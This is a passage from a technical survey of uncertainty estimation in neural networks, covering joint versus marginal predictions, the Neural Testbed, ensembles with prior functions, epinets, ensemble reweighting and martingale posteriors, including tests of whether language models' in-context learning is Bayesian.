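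Accurate marginal predictions come with no such guarantee. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, construct a problem in which correct marginals lead to decisions no better than random. Its smallest version has two labels, which are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability, like two flips of the one-sided coin. An action guesses both labels and earns 1 if exactly one guess is right, so guessing 0 for one label and 1 for the other always succeeds. A model that treats the labels as independent assigns every action an expected reward of ½, which leaves no basis for choosing between them, and a random choice earns ½ on average. The harm is smaller with more labels, and in the version with ten, a random choice earns 0.9.

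### Random problems with a known answer

The Neural Testbed, open-source software from Osband and colleagues, scores methods on artificial classification problems. For each problem, a program draws a random network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and two outputs. It then draws training inputs from a standard normal distribution, divides the network's outputs by a temperature of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5, and samples each label from the resulting probabilities. At the lowest temperature, the labels are almost certain. Training sets range from 1 to 1,000 examples.

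Each method then trains on the examples and predicts the labels of new random inputs, either one at a time or ten together. Its score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and its prediction, averaged over problems. To score predictions of ten labels together, the program applies the joint formula from the first section to 1,000 models drawn from the method.

The exact posterior predictive distribution would get the lowest score possible from the training data, but not zero, because the training data don't fully determine the random network that made the labels. A method's score exceeds that minimum by the method's expected divergence from the exact posterior predictive distribution. Nobody knows the minimum, but it is the same for every method, so the difference between two methods' scores shows how much closer one of them is to the exact distribution.

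| Method | Error on 1 label | Error on 10 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling (SGLD) | 0.122 | 0.947 |

On single labels the methods are nearly indistinguishable, with accuracies all between 79.0% and 79.6%. A single network's error on ten labels should be ten times its error on one, since both its prediction and the true distribution are products over the inputs. The reported figures fit this, apart from what is presumably sampling error. The ordinary ensemble, dropout and variational inference hardly improve on a single network at predicting ten labels together.

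The three methods at the bottom of the table do much better. SGLD has the lowest error, but it needed orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods. It converges to the exact posterior under suitable conditions. A hypermodel generates all the weights of a network from a short random vector, and here it also includes a prior function.

The data come from a small synthetic model, and the conditions favoured some of the methods. Osband and colleagues tuned every method on the Testbed itself, to minimise the one-label error plus a tenth of the ten-label error. They also drew the ensemble's prior functions from the process that generated the problems. Nobody can draw from the true prior in practice, so the ensemble's 1.015 is what prior functions achieve when the prior is right. The ranking of methods by joint error stayed much the same when the random networks had other activation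 functions or between 5 and 100 hidden units. The marginal rankings were less stable and reversed for very different networks. All these variants were still small random networks.

### Randomised prior functions

Prior functions are the only difference between the two ensembles, apart from the tuning. Each member of the ensemble is built in three steps:

- draw a random network p and freeze it;
- train a second network f, from its own random start, so that the sum f(x) + βp(x) fits the training labels, with a penalty on the weights of f;
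- predict with the sum.

The number β sets the size of the prior function p. Where there are training data, f learns to cancel most of p. Far from the data, training doesn't make f cancel p, so the sum keeps much of p's random shape, which differs from member to member.

The straight-line example shows this. Its data are the points (0, 1) and (1, 2), and its MAP prediction at x = 3 is 2.6. If one member has the prior function 0.5 − x and another has its negative, −0.5 + x, with β = 1, then after training with the matching penalty the first predicts 1.2 − 0.1x and the second predicts 0.4 + 1.3x. Their predictions differ by 0.8 at the training input x = 0 and by 0.6 at the training input x = 1. At x = 3 they predict 0.9 and 4.3, a difference of 3.4, and the average is still the MAP prediction of 2.6.

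In a linear model, a prior function has the same effect as the anchors of Pearce and colleagues, because penalizing the weights of f penalizes the distance between the sum's weights and the prior draw. The two methods differ in a neural network, where adding the outputs of two networks is not the same as adding their weights. Like anchors, prior functions leave out the uncertainty that comes from noisy labels. The Testbed's ensemble therefore included, as a tuning option, randomly reweighting the training examples for each member.

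Adding prior functions changed the joint score but not the marginal one because a marginal prediction averages over the ensemble's members and so doesn't reflect the spread among them. In a problem with two classes, every member of an ordinary ensemble might give the first class a probability of 0.5 at an input far from the data. With prior functions, half of the members might give it 0.9 and the other half 0.1, which still averages to 0.5. For two such inputs, so close together that every member treats them alike, the ordinary ensemble gives a probability of 0.25 that both belong to the first class, while the ensemble with prior functions gives (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 0.41. If the first input turns out to belong to the first class, the probability that the second does too rises to 0.82 with prior functions but stays at 0.5 in the ordinary ensemble.

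Prior functions can sometimes harm the marginal prediction. In regression, the spread among members widens the predicted distribution for a single input too. In classification, if every member would give a probability of 0.9 at some input without prior functions, adding large ones pulls the average towards 0.5. The Testbed's tuning took the one-label error into account, which would have ruled out prior functions that did much such harm.

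Osband and colleagues plotted the members' predictions for one problem. The two ensembles had similar average predictions, but the members of the ordinary ensemble all drew roughly the same boundary between the classes, while those with prior functions drew a variety of boundaries. The benefit of prior functions was largest with few training examples and grew with the number of labels predicted together. In two dimensions, 100 examples already cover the space well, so a prior function adds little.

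### Dropout masks

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout also does so at prediction time and averages over many selections, or masks. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to view this as approximate Bayesian inference. The mask is then the random part of θ, and the Bayesian formula requires the same mask for all inputs within a draw:

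(1/M) Σₘ ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, maskₘ).

Standard deep learning software instead draws a separate mask for every example in a batch. Anyone who passes ten test inputs through such a network, multiplies the ten label probabilities and averages over many passes is then estimating

∏ᵢ [average over masks of p(yᵢ | xᵢ, mask)].

When a new mask is drawn for each input, as when any θ is redrawn for each input, the joint prediction becomes a product of marginals, however many passes one makes. Suppose half of the masks give an image a probability of 0.9 for the first class and half give 0.1. For two copies of the image, a shared mask gives a probability of 0.41 that both labels are the first class, while fresh masks give 0.25, as if the labels were independent. Tests of accuracy or calibration use only marginal predictions, so they cannot detect this mistake. Variational inference has the same problem if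 the software draws new weight noise for each example, a common way to make training less noisy.

Sharing the mask restores the dependence, but not necessarily the right amount of it. The Testbed's scoring rule applies one model per draw to all ten inputs, and dropout still scored 1.347, close to the score of a single network. One likely reason is that the user fixes the dropout rate before training. The masks are as random after a million examples as after ten, and only the trained weights can reduce their effect. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Osband and colleagues found that dropout noticeably improved joint predictions, but it needed ten passes through the network and did worse than an ensemble that used a similar amount of computation at prediction time.

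### Testing in many dimensions

The Testbed's first version has only two input dimensions because its ten-label test stops working in higher dimensions. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen et al., 2022) explains the problem with a bag of coins, each with an unknown probability of heads drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A test picks a coin at random for each of ten flips, and only flips of the same coin are related. With 1,000 coins, repeats are so rare that a model treating all flips as independent and fair scores only about 0.0025 worse than the best possible prediction. Yet that model learns nothing from earlier flips, so it would be useless for finding a coin that usually lands heads.

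Random inputs in many dimensions are like coins drawn from a large bag, because they are nearly always far apart. In a simple classification model with five or more input dimensions, even 10,000 labels at once were too few for the ideal predictor to have half the error of a predictor that always gives 50%. Predicting ten labels for the same input does not solve the problem, because a model that assumes every coin has the same bias then gets the best possible score, even though it would apply the results of one coin to all the others.

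Their solution, dyadic sampling, picks two inputs at random and fills a batch of ten by randomly choosing one of them each time. The batch nearly always contains copies of both inputs, so to score well a model must predict strong dependence between the labels of copies and the right amount of dependence between the labels of the two inputs. If a batch contains five flips of each of two coins, the independent model scores about 0.74 worse than the ideal prediction, roughly 300 times the gap when the coins are picked at random.

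With 100 input dimensions, the ordinary ten-label test no longer separated the methods. Dyadic sampling did, and it gave the same ranking as the original test had in two dimensions. Prior functions still helped, and they helped with larger training sets as the number of dimensions rose, so the two-dimensional results had understated their value.

Dyadic sampling also made it possible to test the methods on real data. Osband and colleagues used ten datasets, ranging from 120 measurements of iris flowers to 240,000 handwritten digits, each at its full size and cut down to 10, 100 and 1,000 examples. After tuning, the methods' marginal predictions did not differ significantly, while their joint predictions differed greatly. Across seven methods, joint error on real data had a correlation of 0.94 with joint error on the synthetic Testbed.

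For real data the true probabilities are unknown, so the score is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded labels, and every copy of an image has the same label. The test therefore mostly measures whether a model predicts that identical images share a label. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that one could design a model that does well on dyadic batches but badly on joint predictions in general. In *Epistemic Neural Networks* they randomly cropped and flipped each copy so that no two inputs in a batch were identical, and the comparison between methods changed little.

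### Epistemic neural networks and the epinet

Ensembles need many members for good joint predictions, and each member is a complete network. *Epistemic Neural Networks* looks for something cheaper by asking only for the predictions, not for a distribution over a network's weights. An epistemic neural network takes an input x and a random index z, which comes from a fixed distribution, and predicts with

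∫ [∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)] P(z) dz.

This is the Bayesian formula with z in place of θ, so the labels are conditionally independent given z. In a deep ensemble, z indexes the members. Osband and colleagues prove that every Bayesian neural network can be written in this form, but that some epistemic neural networks cannot be written as Bayesian neural networks. For example, a linear model wᵀx plus a random offset z is an epistemic neural network, but no distribution over w alone can reproduce it, because wᵀx is always zero at x = 0.

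Their main example, the epinet, is a small network that one adds to a large trained one, the base network. Its output is

f(x, z) = μ(x) + L(φ(x), z) + P(φ(x), z),

where μ is the output of the base network and φ(x) its features, such as the values in its last hidden layer. L is a small trainable network and P a fixed random one, which acts as a prior function. Training L does not change the features. One pass through the base network is enough for any number of draws of z, since only the small parts have to run again. In the simplest case z is a single number and the epinet multiplies it by some s(x). If μ(x) = 0 and s(x) = 2.2 in a two-class problem, then z = 1 gives a probability of 0.9 and z = −1 gives 0.1.

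The base network's weights are fixed and z is the only source of randomness, so the full model is a partially stochastic network that takes noise as an additional input, as in the proof by Sharma and colleagues. Here, all test inputs share the same noise.

Osband and colleagues prove that an epinet can learn to make joint predictions from an ordinary loss on single labels in a linear model with Gaussian noise, if the training labels also receive artificial noise that depends on z. They give each training example i its own random direction cᵢ and add noise proportional to cᵢᵀz to its label. In many dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular, so different examples receive almost independent noise. Each z then corresponds to one ensemble member with its own prior draw and its own noisy labels, and training such members gives exact posterior draws in a linear model. The predictions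 converge to the exact Bayesian ones as the number of components in z grows. The experiments on the Testbed and on ImageNet left out the artificial noise, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

On ImageNet, the base was a trained ResNet with frozen weights, and z had 30 components. L had 50 hidden units. P combined a random network of the same design with 30 tiny random convolutional networks that read the image directly, which helps against the feature collapse described earlier. The epinet trained for 9 passes through the data, compared with 90 for the base network.

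The epinet's marginal predictions were about as good as the plain ResNet's. Its joint predictions, measured with dyadic sampling, were far better than those of an ensemble of 100 ResNets, and it had fewer parameters than two ResNets. A thousand draws of z added less than half as much computation as the base network uses. Results were similar on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the Testbed. On the Testbed, the epinet also compared well with the ensemble with prior functions. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports that the advantage in joint predictions persists when the test images differ from the training images.

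These results depend on well-chosen settings. Performance on ImageNet fell quickly when the prior networks' outputs were too large. Sharpening each draw's probabilities after training helped, most of all for joint predictions. This gain may partly come from the test itself, because confident draws score well on batches in which every copy of an image has the same label. Photographs also have no known prior, so the ImageNet score cannot measure how close an epinet comes to any network's exact posterior predictive distribution. Only the synthetic Testbed allows that comparison.

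### Bandits

The practical argument for joint predictions is that they lead to better decisions, and Osband and colleagues tested this on bandit problems. A program repeatedly chooses among 1,000 actions, each a random point in 50 dimensions. Each choice earns a reward of 0 or 1, and a random neural network determines the probability of a 1. Like the program in the wheel bandit, this one uses Thompson sampling. Its performance is measured by regret, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action.

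Methods with a lower ten-label error on the two-dimensional Testbed had much lower regret over 50,000 steps, while one-label error did not correlate significantly with regret. SGLD was too slow to include. The link between ten-label error and regret is plausible, since a program stops exploring if the models it draws are too alike. Wen and colleagues also prove that a variant of Thompson sampling achieves nearly the lowest possible regret if the joint predictions are accurate. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) uses the epinet for Thompson sampling.

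### Choosing molecules in batches

Drug developers make and test compounds in batches and care mostly about the best compound in each batch. As in the film problem, 25 close relatives of one promising molecule are likely to fail together. In Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025), *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, a team at Terray Therapeutics uses epinets to choose batches. With one of their two selection rules, they look for the batch whose best compound has the highest expected potency. Each draw of z gives a potency for every compound, so they take the maximum over the batch for each draw and then average these maximums. Using 5,000 draws for 50,000 compounds took 13 seconds on one graphics processor.

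They compared three prior networks: a linear one, one that used random waves, and one pretrained to imitate random functions drawn from a Gaussian process and transformed to have the skewed values typical of potency measurements. On synthetic data, all three gave similar marginal predictions, but the pretrained network made the best joint predictions and the linear one made the worst.

The main benchmark contained 13,201 known inhibitors of EGFR, a protein that cancer drugs target, among some 33,000 computer-generated decoys. Each method chose 25 compounds in each of 50 rounds. The table shows the average potency of the ten best compounds each method found, as a fraction of the highest potency in the dataset. Potency is measured on a logarithmic scale.

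| Method | Potency of the ten best |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.830 |
| MAP network, highest predictions | 0.869 |
| Epinet, linear prior | 0.897 |
| Epinet, random waves | 0.904 |
| Epinet, pretrained prior | 0.913 |

The epinets in the table all used the expected-maximum rule. The one with the pretrained prior found a compound as good as the MAP network's best in about a fifth as many rounds. The size of this gain is uncertain because Wang-Henderson and colleagues labelled the decoys with a function from the same family as the one that trained the prior, so the prior suited this benchmark unusually well. The MAP baseline also differs from the epinets in both model and selection rule, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from joint predictions. In a second test, on 50,000 of the company's own compounds with real measurements, the batch rules again beat picking the highest predictions,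 and cutting the number of draws from 5,000 to 10 made them worse.

### Language models and labels for biased data

Other recent work uses epinets to decide which data to collect or how much to trust them. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) attaches an epinet to the last hidden layer of the language model BERT to select the sentences the model is most unsure about, which people then label. Wang-Henderson and colleagues mention earlier work by the DeepMind group on fine-tuning language models, in which the epinet was just a linear layer. Neither application directly tests joint predictions, because a sentence's uncertainty score concerns one label at a time.

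*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) uses an epinet for regression. The epinet supplies the uncertainty about the function, and a separate output predicts the label noise. Disagreement between draws of z guides the choice of new examples. In *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program learns to act from a fixed record of past decisions. The epinet's prior network keeps the program's estimates uncertain where the record has few examples, which makes the program more cautious there.

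*A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (Mittal, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies how to evaluate a predictive model when the labelled data are biased, as when a hospital has diagnoses only for patients whom doctors chose to screen. The method simulates labels for a candidate batch from the current model, updates the model on them, and looks for the batch that leaves the least expected variance in the estimate of the predictor's error. The simulated labels must be drawn jointly, because independent draws would treat two patients from the same unscreened group as if they provided separate information.

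A small test used an ensemble with prior functions. The labelled data came from one of four clusters, and the method could choose two more points to label. The estimate of the predictor's error was off by 45 with the method's choice, 136 with random choice, and 162 with the two most uncertain points. The most uncertain points can lie close together and give the model nearly the same information.

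Mittal and colleagues also tested the models they relied on with records of intensive-care patients, making the training data progressively less representative. Joint predictions for the missing kinds of patients often became much worse, even for methods that had done well without the bias. Reducing the size of the prior functions in an ensemble improved predictions for familiar patients but worsened them for unfamiliar ones. Tuning is usually done on held-out data from the same biased source, so it selects the wrong size for unfamiliar patients.

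In another experiment, they trained models on one cluster of patients and then supplied data from a second. The epinet started with the best joint predictions for the second cluster, but improved much less than hypermodels and ensembles with prior functions once it received data from that cluster.

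## Updating an ensemble on new data without retraining

When new labels arrive, one can retrain every member of an ensemble on the enlarged dataset, but this can cost as much as building the ensemble did. The conditional-probability rule from the two-coin example offers a cheaper way: divide the joint probability of y₁ and y₂ by the marginal probability of y₁. Fortini and Petrone, in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, describe Bayesian prediction rules in general as learning rules of this kind. For an ensemble of M equally weighted members, the division gives

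p(y₂ | x₂, x₁, y₁) = Σₘ wₘ p(y₂ | x₂, θₘ), with wₘ = p(y₁ | x₁, θₘ) / Σₖ p(y₁ | x₁, θₖ).

Each network's weight in the ensemble average is multiplied by the probability that network gave to the observed label, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to one. The networks' parameters stay fixed.

### Three members

Suppose three members assign a label probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the label occurs. Their weights change from one third each to 0.9/1.5, 0.5/1.5 and 0.1/1.5. The table shows the weights as the same label keeps occurring. For comparison, the last column shows the exact Bayesian prediction for a coin whose bias has a uniform prior between 0 and 1.

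| Times the label has occurred | Weights of the three members | Ensemble's next prediction | Any bias possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.33, 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The ensemble collapses onto one member because the ratio of two members' weights is a product with one factor per label, so even a small advantage per label grows exponentially with the number of labels. The posterior over a continuous bias also narrows, but it always includes other values close to the best one and can keep moving towards 1, whereas the ensemble has no member with a bias above 0.9.

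The weight can also collapse onto a member that predicts poorly. If the label occurs 70 times in 100, the middle member gets more than 99.9% of the weight and the ensemble predicts 0.5, although an equal average of the first two members would predict 0.7.

The average of M likelihoods is at most the largest of them and at least the largest divided by M. The total negative log-likelihood of a sequence predicted by reweighting is therefore at least that of the best member and at most log M higher. Reweighting thus finds the best member quickly but cannot predict the whole sequence better than that member does. For the five labels above, the best member scores 0.53 and reweighting scores 1.57, which is below the upper limit of 0.53 + log 3 = 1.63.

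### Reweighting against retraining

Reweighting the exact posterior to account for new data gives the same answer as recomputing it from all the data, but reweighting an ensemble generally gives a different answer from retraining it, because retraining moves the members to new parameter settings.

In the straight-line example, the members of an ordinary ensemble are identical, so they all assign the same probability to a new label and reweighting changes nothing. Retraining after observing a label of 4 at x = 2 moves the prediction at x = 3 from 2.6 to 4.6, the exact Bayesian answer. An ensemble of very many exact posterior draws would reach the same answer by reweighting alone.

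Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022), in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning*, measured how far reweighting, which they call online Bayesian inference, falls short of retraining. They used Monte Carlo dropout on images of handwritten digits, with each mask shared by all inputs. The training examples came either in random order or with the most informative first, chosen with knowledge of their labels. With the second order, the model reached 90% accuracy with only 70 examples. Starting from 20 examples, they compared three ways of handling the next five: ignoring them, reweighting 10,000 masks, and retraining. The table shows the average change relative to ignoring the new examples.

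| Order of examples | Method | Negative log-likelihood | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Reweighting | +0.16 | −5.7 points |
| Informative | Retraining | −0.062 | +2.0 points |
| Random | Reweighting | 0.00 | 0.0 points |
| Random | Retraining | −0.075 | +1.8 points |

Reweighting did not help on random examples and did considerable harm on informative ones, where an update matters most, probably because very few masks fit several surprising labels at once. If one mask in ten fits each label, independently, only one in 100,000 fits five labels. The weight then falls on the few masks that happen to fit best, which may predict poorly elsewhere. Kirsch and colleagues attribute the failure to the high dimension of the parameter space. They suspect that a deep ensemble, with far fewer members, would run out of useful ones even sooner, but they did not test this. The experiment also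 does not show whether the problem was too few draws or the distribution they came from, since the dropout distribution only roughly approximates the posterior.

Kirsch and colleagues also explain when each score is appropriate. By the chain rule, the joint negative log-likelihood of a sequence is the sum of the losses a model would incur if it predicted the labels one at a time, updating on each before predicting the next. The joint score therefore measures how well a model predicts as it learns during use, while the marginal score suits a model that stays fixed.

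### What a learner must keep

Someone who cares only about marginal predictions might hope to update them directly and forget the joint ones. Wen and colleagues prove that this fails if the learner cannot return to old data. Their learner has a store of information that it updates from the previous store, the newest example and the time. Its loss at each step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exact marginal prediction for the next label and its own. If its total expected loss from some step onwards is at most ε, then

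I(future labels; store) ≥ I(future labels; data so far) − ε,

where I is the mutual information given the inputs. The store must keep all the information that the data hold about the future labels jointly, except for at most ε.

Suppose two coins have unknown biases, each uniform between 0 and 1, and are flipped seven times in total. In one history, the first coin landed heads on its only flip and the second landed heads three times in six. In another, all seven flips were of the first coin, which landed heads five times. In both histories, the probability of heads on the next flip is ⅔ for the first coin and ½ for the second. But if the first coin lands heads once more, its probability of heads should rise to ¾ in the first history and only to 0.7 in the second. A learner that kept only the two marginal predictions and the total number of flips could not determine which update is correct.

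The theorem specifies what information the learner must keep, but it does not require the learner to represent the joint prediction explicitly. Storing the whole dataset is enough, and anyone who retrains an ensemble from scratch already does this.

### The martingale property

Some predictive models have no random parameters to reweight. A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, a process called in-context learning. Its predictions may still match those of some Bayesian model.

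Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, test a necessary condition, the martingale property. The current prediction must equal the average of the predictions the model would make after one more observation, weighted by the model's own probabilities for that observation:

p(y | D) = Σ p(y′ | D) p(y | D, y′), summed over the possible next labels y′.

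A reweighted ensemble always has this property. The three members above together predict 0.5 at first. After reweighting, they predict 0.71 if the label occurs and 0.29 if it does not. Each outcome has probability one half, so the average prediction is still 0.5.

Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug trial in which outcomes are known for 50 of 100 patients, and the company asks a language model to generate the other 50 before deciding whether to stop early. The generated patients contain no new evidence, so on average they should not change the prediction for any patient. If they do, the prediction depends on how many patients the company generates first.

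For a coin flip, the property is p = p·p₁ + (1 − p)·p₀, where p is the current probability of heads, p₁ is the probability after another head, and p₀ is the probability after a tail. This rearranges to p(1 − p₁) = (1 − p)p₀, which means the next two flips are as likely to be heads then tails as tails then heads. If the predictions also depend only on how many heads and tails came before, swapping neighbouring flips doesn't change the probability of a sequence. Such swaps can turn any order into any other, so the sequence is exchangeable and de Finetti's theorem supplies a Bayesian model.

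The martingale property alone is weaker than exchangeability, which requires that the probability of a sequence not depend on its order. For example, suppose a forecaster starts with a 0.5 probability of heads, then moves it halfway towards 1 after each head and halfway towards 0 after each tail. These forecasts satisfy the martingale property, but they give heads, heads, tails a probability of 0.047 and tails, heads, heads a probability of 0.078.

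### Implicitly Bayesian prediction rules

In *Implicitly Bayesian Prediction Rules in Deep Learning*, Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2024) call a prediction rule implicitly Bayesian if it makes the same predictions as some Bayesian model, whether or not it contains a prior or a posterior. They propose a measure of how close a rule is to being implicitly Bayesian, apply it to several prediction strategies, and prove that an opponent can easily exploit an agent that bets according to a rule that is not implicitly Bayesian.

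For example, suppose a forecaster gives each of two flips a 0.5 probability of heads, but would change the second probability to 0.8 after a head and 0.4 after a tail. These average 0.6, not 0.5, so the martingale property fails and an opponent can exploit the forecaster. The forecaster buys and sells tickets that pay 1 for heads, at prices equal to its current probabilities. The opponent buys one ticket on the second flip for 0.5 and sells 0.4 of a ticket on the first flip for 0.2. After a head, the opponent sells the second-flip ticket back for 0.8, gaining 0.3, and loses 0.2 on the first flip. After a tail, the opponent sells it back for 0.4, losing 0.1, and gains 0.2 on the first flip. The profit is 0.1 either way.

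Reweighting an ensemble's members by the likelihood each assigns to the new data is Bayesian updating from a prior that gives every member equal weight. The updating is therefore coherent, meaning that no set of bets placed before and after it can guarantee the ensemble a loss. Retraining is not coherent in general, but it predicted much better than reweighting in the experiment with digits, so coherent updating does not ensure good predictions.

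### Parameter uncertainty from simulated data

Fong et al. (2022) use the martingale property to derive uncertainty about parameters from a prediction rule alone. They draw the next observation from the current prediction, add it to the data as if it were real, update the prediction, and repeat many times. The martingale property ensures that the predictions converge, and the limit gives one draw of the parameter. Repeating the whole simulation gives many draws from what is called the martingale posterior.

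In each long simulation from the three-member ensemble, all the weight ends up on one member, and the label occurs about 90%, 50% or 10% of the time, depending on the member. Before any real data, each of these three results has probability one third. After the label has occurred once in the real data, the probabilities are 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07, which are the members' weights. This collapse onto one member harms an ensemble on a real stream of data, but in a simulation it shows which member was drawn.

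The method also works for rules that are not exchangeable, and it shows their implicit assumptions. The forecaster who moves halfway towards each outcome always ends at a prediction of 0 or 1, like someone who believes that the coin always lands on the same side. The speed at which the updates shrink thus determines the width of the martingale posterior.

*Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) relaxes the condition further by allowing rules that satisfy it only approximately, as long as their simulated observations still become exchangeable in the long run. *Martingale Posterior Neural Processes* uses a martingale posterior to represent uncertainty in networks that learn distributions over functions. *Martingale Posterior Neural Networks for Fast Sequential Decision Making* (Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2025) uses a network to represent the prediction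 for the next observation directly and updates that prediction after each observation, which avoids a posterior over the weights.

### Language models given examples in their prompt

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Each prompt contained random draws from a known distribution, and the model generated many continuations of it. Falck and colleagues checked whether later generated values have the same average as the first, and whether a generated value is related to distant later values as strongly as to the next one. They compared the results with the range that a reference Bayesian model produces under the same procedure.

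When the prompt contained 50 flips of a biased coin and the models generated 25 flips, most stayed within the range, although GPT-4 did not for two of the three biases. Violations were more common with 100 generated flips. When the prompt contained 100 draws from a Gaussian with mean −1 and the models generated 50 values, every model shown except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed in a text version about symptoms and diseases.

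Errors accumulate over longer continuations. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step does so at least once in 22% of continuations of length 25 and in 63% of those of length 100. For this reason, Falck and colleagues mostly used short continuations, and failures on these are stronger evidence than failures on long ones. They also checked whether uncertainty about the coin's bias shrinks at the Bayesian rate as the prompt grows. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and at closer to the right rate in the larger GPT-3 and in Mistral. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and the tests used simple artificial data, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

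The failures matter for methods that assume the property. *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei, 2024) uses simulated data to decide whether a language model suits a task. The model extends the examples in the prompt to a much larger dataset, which stands in for one draw of the parameters. It then generates replicas of the test data, and the check measures how often a replica fits the extended dataset as badly as the real test examples do. If this rarely happens, the model is judged unsuitable. Jesson and colleagues prove that with infinitely long extensions this equals a standard Bayesian check, provided that the model is exchangeable or nearly so, the assumption that Falck and colleagues found violated.

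Ye and Namkoong instead train a transformer with exchangeability built in. It learns from many sequences, each with its own hidden parameter, to predict every observation from the earlier ones. They regard this as empirical Bayes, but the prior comes from other sequences, whereas the prior that Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues attribute to a deep ensemble comes from the same data used to update it. Ordinary transformers are sensitive to order because they receive each observation's position. Ye and Namkoong tried shuffling the training sequences, adding a penalty for sensitivity to order, and changing the mask that controls which observations the network can attend to. The mask worked best, giving simulated draws much closer to the exact posterior with 41 times fewer parameters in the network.

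They also analyse sequences longer than those seen in training. If the model is exchangeable and its d-dimensional hidden parameter meets some regularity conditions, its excess loss per observation over the best available parameter setting shrinks roughly as (d/2T) log T, where T is the sequence length. This holds even if the implicit prior is wrong, as long as it gives some probability to the neighbourhood of the best setting.

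### A martingale on a network's weights

Ordinary networks do not update themselves when they read new data, but gradient steps can play the same role. Zhumekenov, Jasra and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Based Martingale Posteriors for Deep Neural Networks*, start from a trained network and repeat three steps:

- pick a random training input;
- draw a label for it from the network's own current prediction;
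- move the weights by a small gradient step that makes this label more probable.

The update is θₖ = θₖ₋₁ + γₖ ∇ log p(yₖ | xₖ, θₖ₋₁). The label yₖ is sampled from the network's own prediction, so the gradient is zero on average and the weights move randomly with no preferred direction. The step size is γₖ = τ/(N + k), where N is the size of the training set, k is the number of simulated labels and τ is a scale factor. Because the steps shrink as k grows, the weights settle at a random limit. Each run gives one parameter draw, and runs can proceed in parallel. The weights are exactly a martingale, but the predictions are only approximately one because they depend nonlinearly on the weights.

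The steps also need the right scale in each direction. Suppose there is one parameter, τ = 1, and the gradient has variance F, called the Fisher information. The limit then has variance of about F/N, while the posterior for a large dataset has variance 1/(NF). Dividing each step by F corrects this. Otherwise, the draws spread too widely if F is above 1 and too narrowly if it is below 1. For a network, F is a matrix, which Zhumekenov and colleagues approximated in several ways.

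They first tested a network with 20 parameters on 500 points, which it had to classify as inside or outside a circle. The reference was a single chain of a self-tuning version of HMC, and every run started from the average of that chain's draws. The last column shows the variance, across draws, of the network's raw score before the final sigmoid.

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error | Disagreement | Score variance |
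|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.167 | 2.1% | 0.012 | 0.95 |
| No correction | 0.232 | 9.2% | 0.171 | 9.46 |
| One number per parameter, fixed | 0.169 | 2.2% | 0.013 | 0.50 |
| Blocks of the matrix, updated during the run | 0.187 | 4.5% | 0.046 | 1.70 |
| Full matrix, fixed | 0.339 | 17.0% | 0.385 | 128.86 |

On the first three measures, the fixed single numbers came closer to HMC than the blocks did. Zhumekenov and colleagues nevertheless recommend the blocks and dismiss the single numbers as nearly deterministic, although disagreement was just as low under HMC. The blocks took 163 seconds on six processor threads and HMC took 405 seconds on one, so HMC used less computation in total. The reference chain also explored only one peak of the posterior.

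The second test used a network with 47,154 parameters that classifies handwritten digits. Its MAP estimate had an accuracy of 98.77% and a negative log-likelihood of 0.038. Without correction, 100 runs of a million steps each reproduced these numbers and had a disagreement of 0.0002, so more than an hour of computation added almost nothing to the MAP estimate. The draws were too narrow, as in the case above, probably because a network that is nearly certain of its labels has tiny gradients. Correcting with one number per parameter made the draws spread far too widely. In the worst version, accuracy fell only to 98.37%, but the negative log-likelihood rose to 0.991 and the disagreement to 1.88 (the maximum for ten classes is 2.30). Recomputing the correction during the run reduced these to 0.094 and 0.17, but the negative log-likelihood was still much worse than the MAP estimate's. Zhumekenov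 and colleagues suspect that treating the parameters separately ignores correlations that matter in a deep network. Storing the full matrix would take about 9 gigabytes even for this small network, and they leave smaller layer-by-layer approximations to later work.

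## Errors that all ensemble members share

Reweighting an ensemble's members can improve its prediction only where the members differ. If they all make the same wrong prediction for an input, their disagreement there is zero, and a label for that input leaves their weights unchanged. The value of the ensemble's uncertainty estimates therefore depends on how much of their error the members share.

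### Recoverable and shared loss

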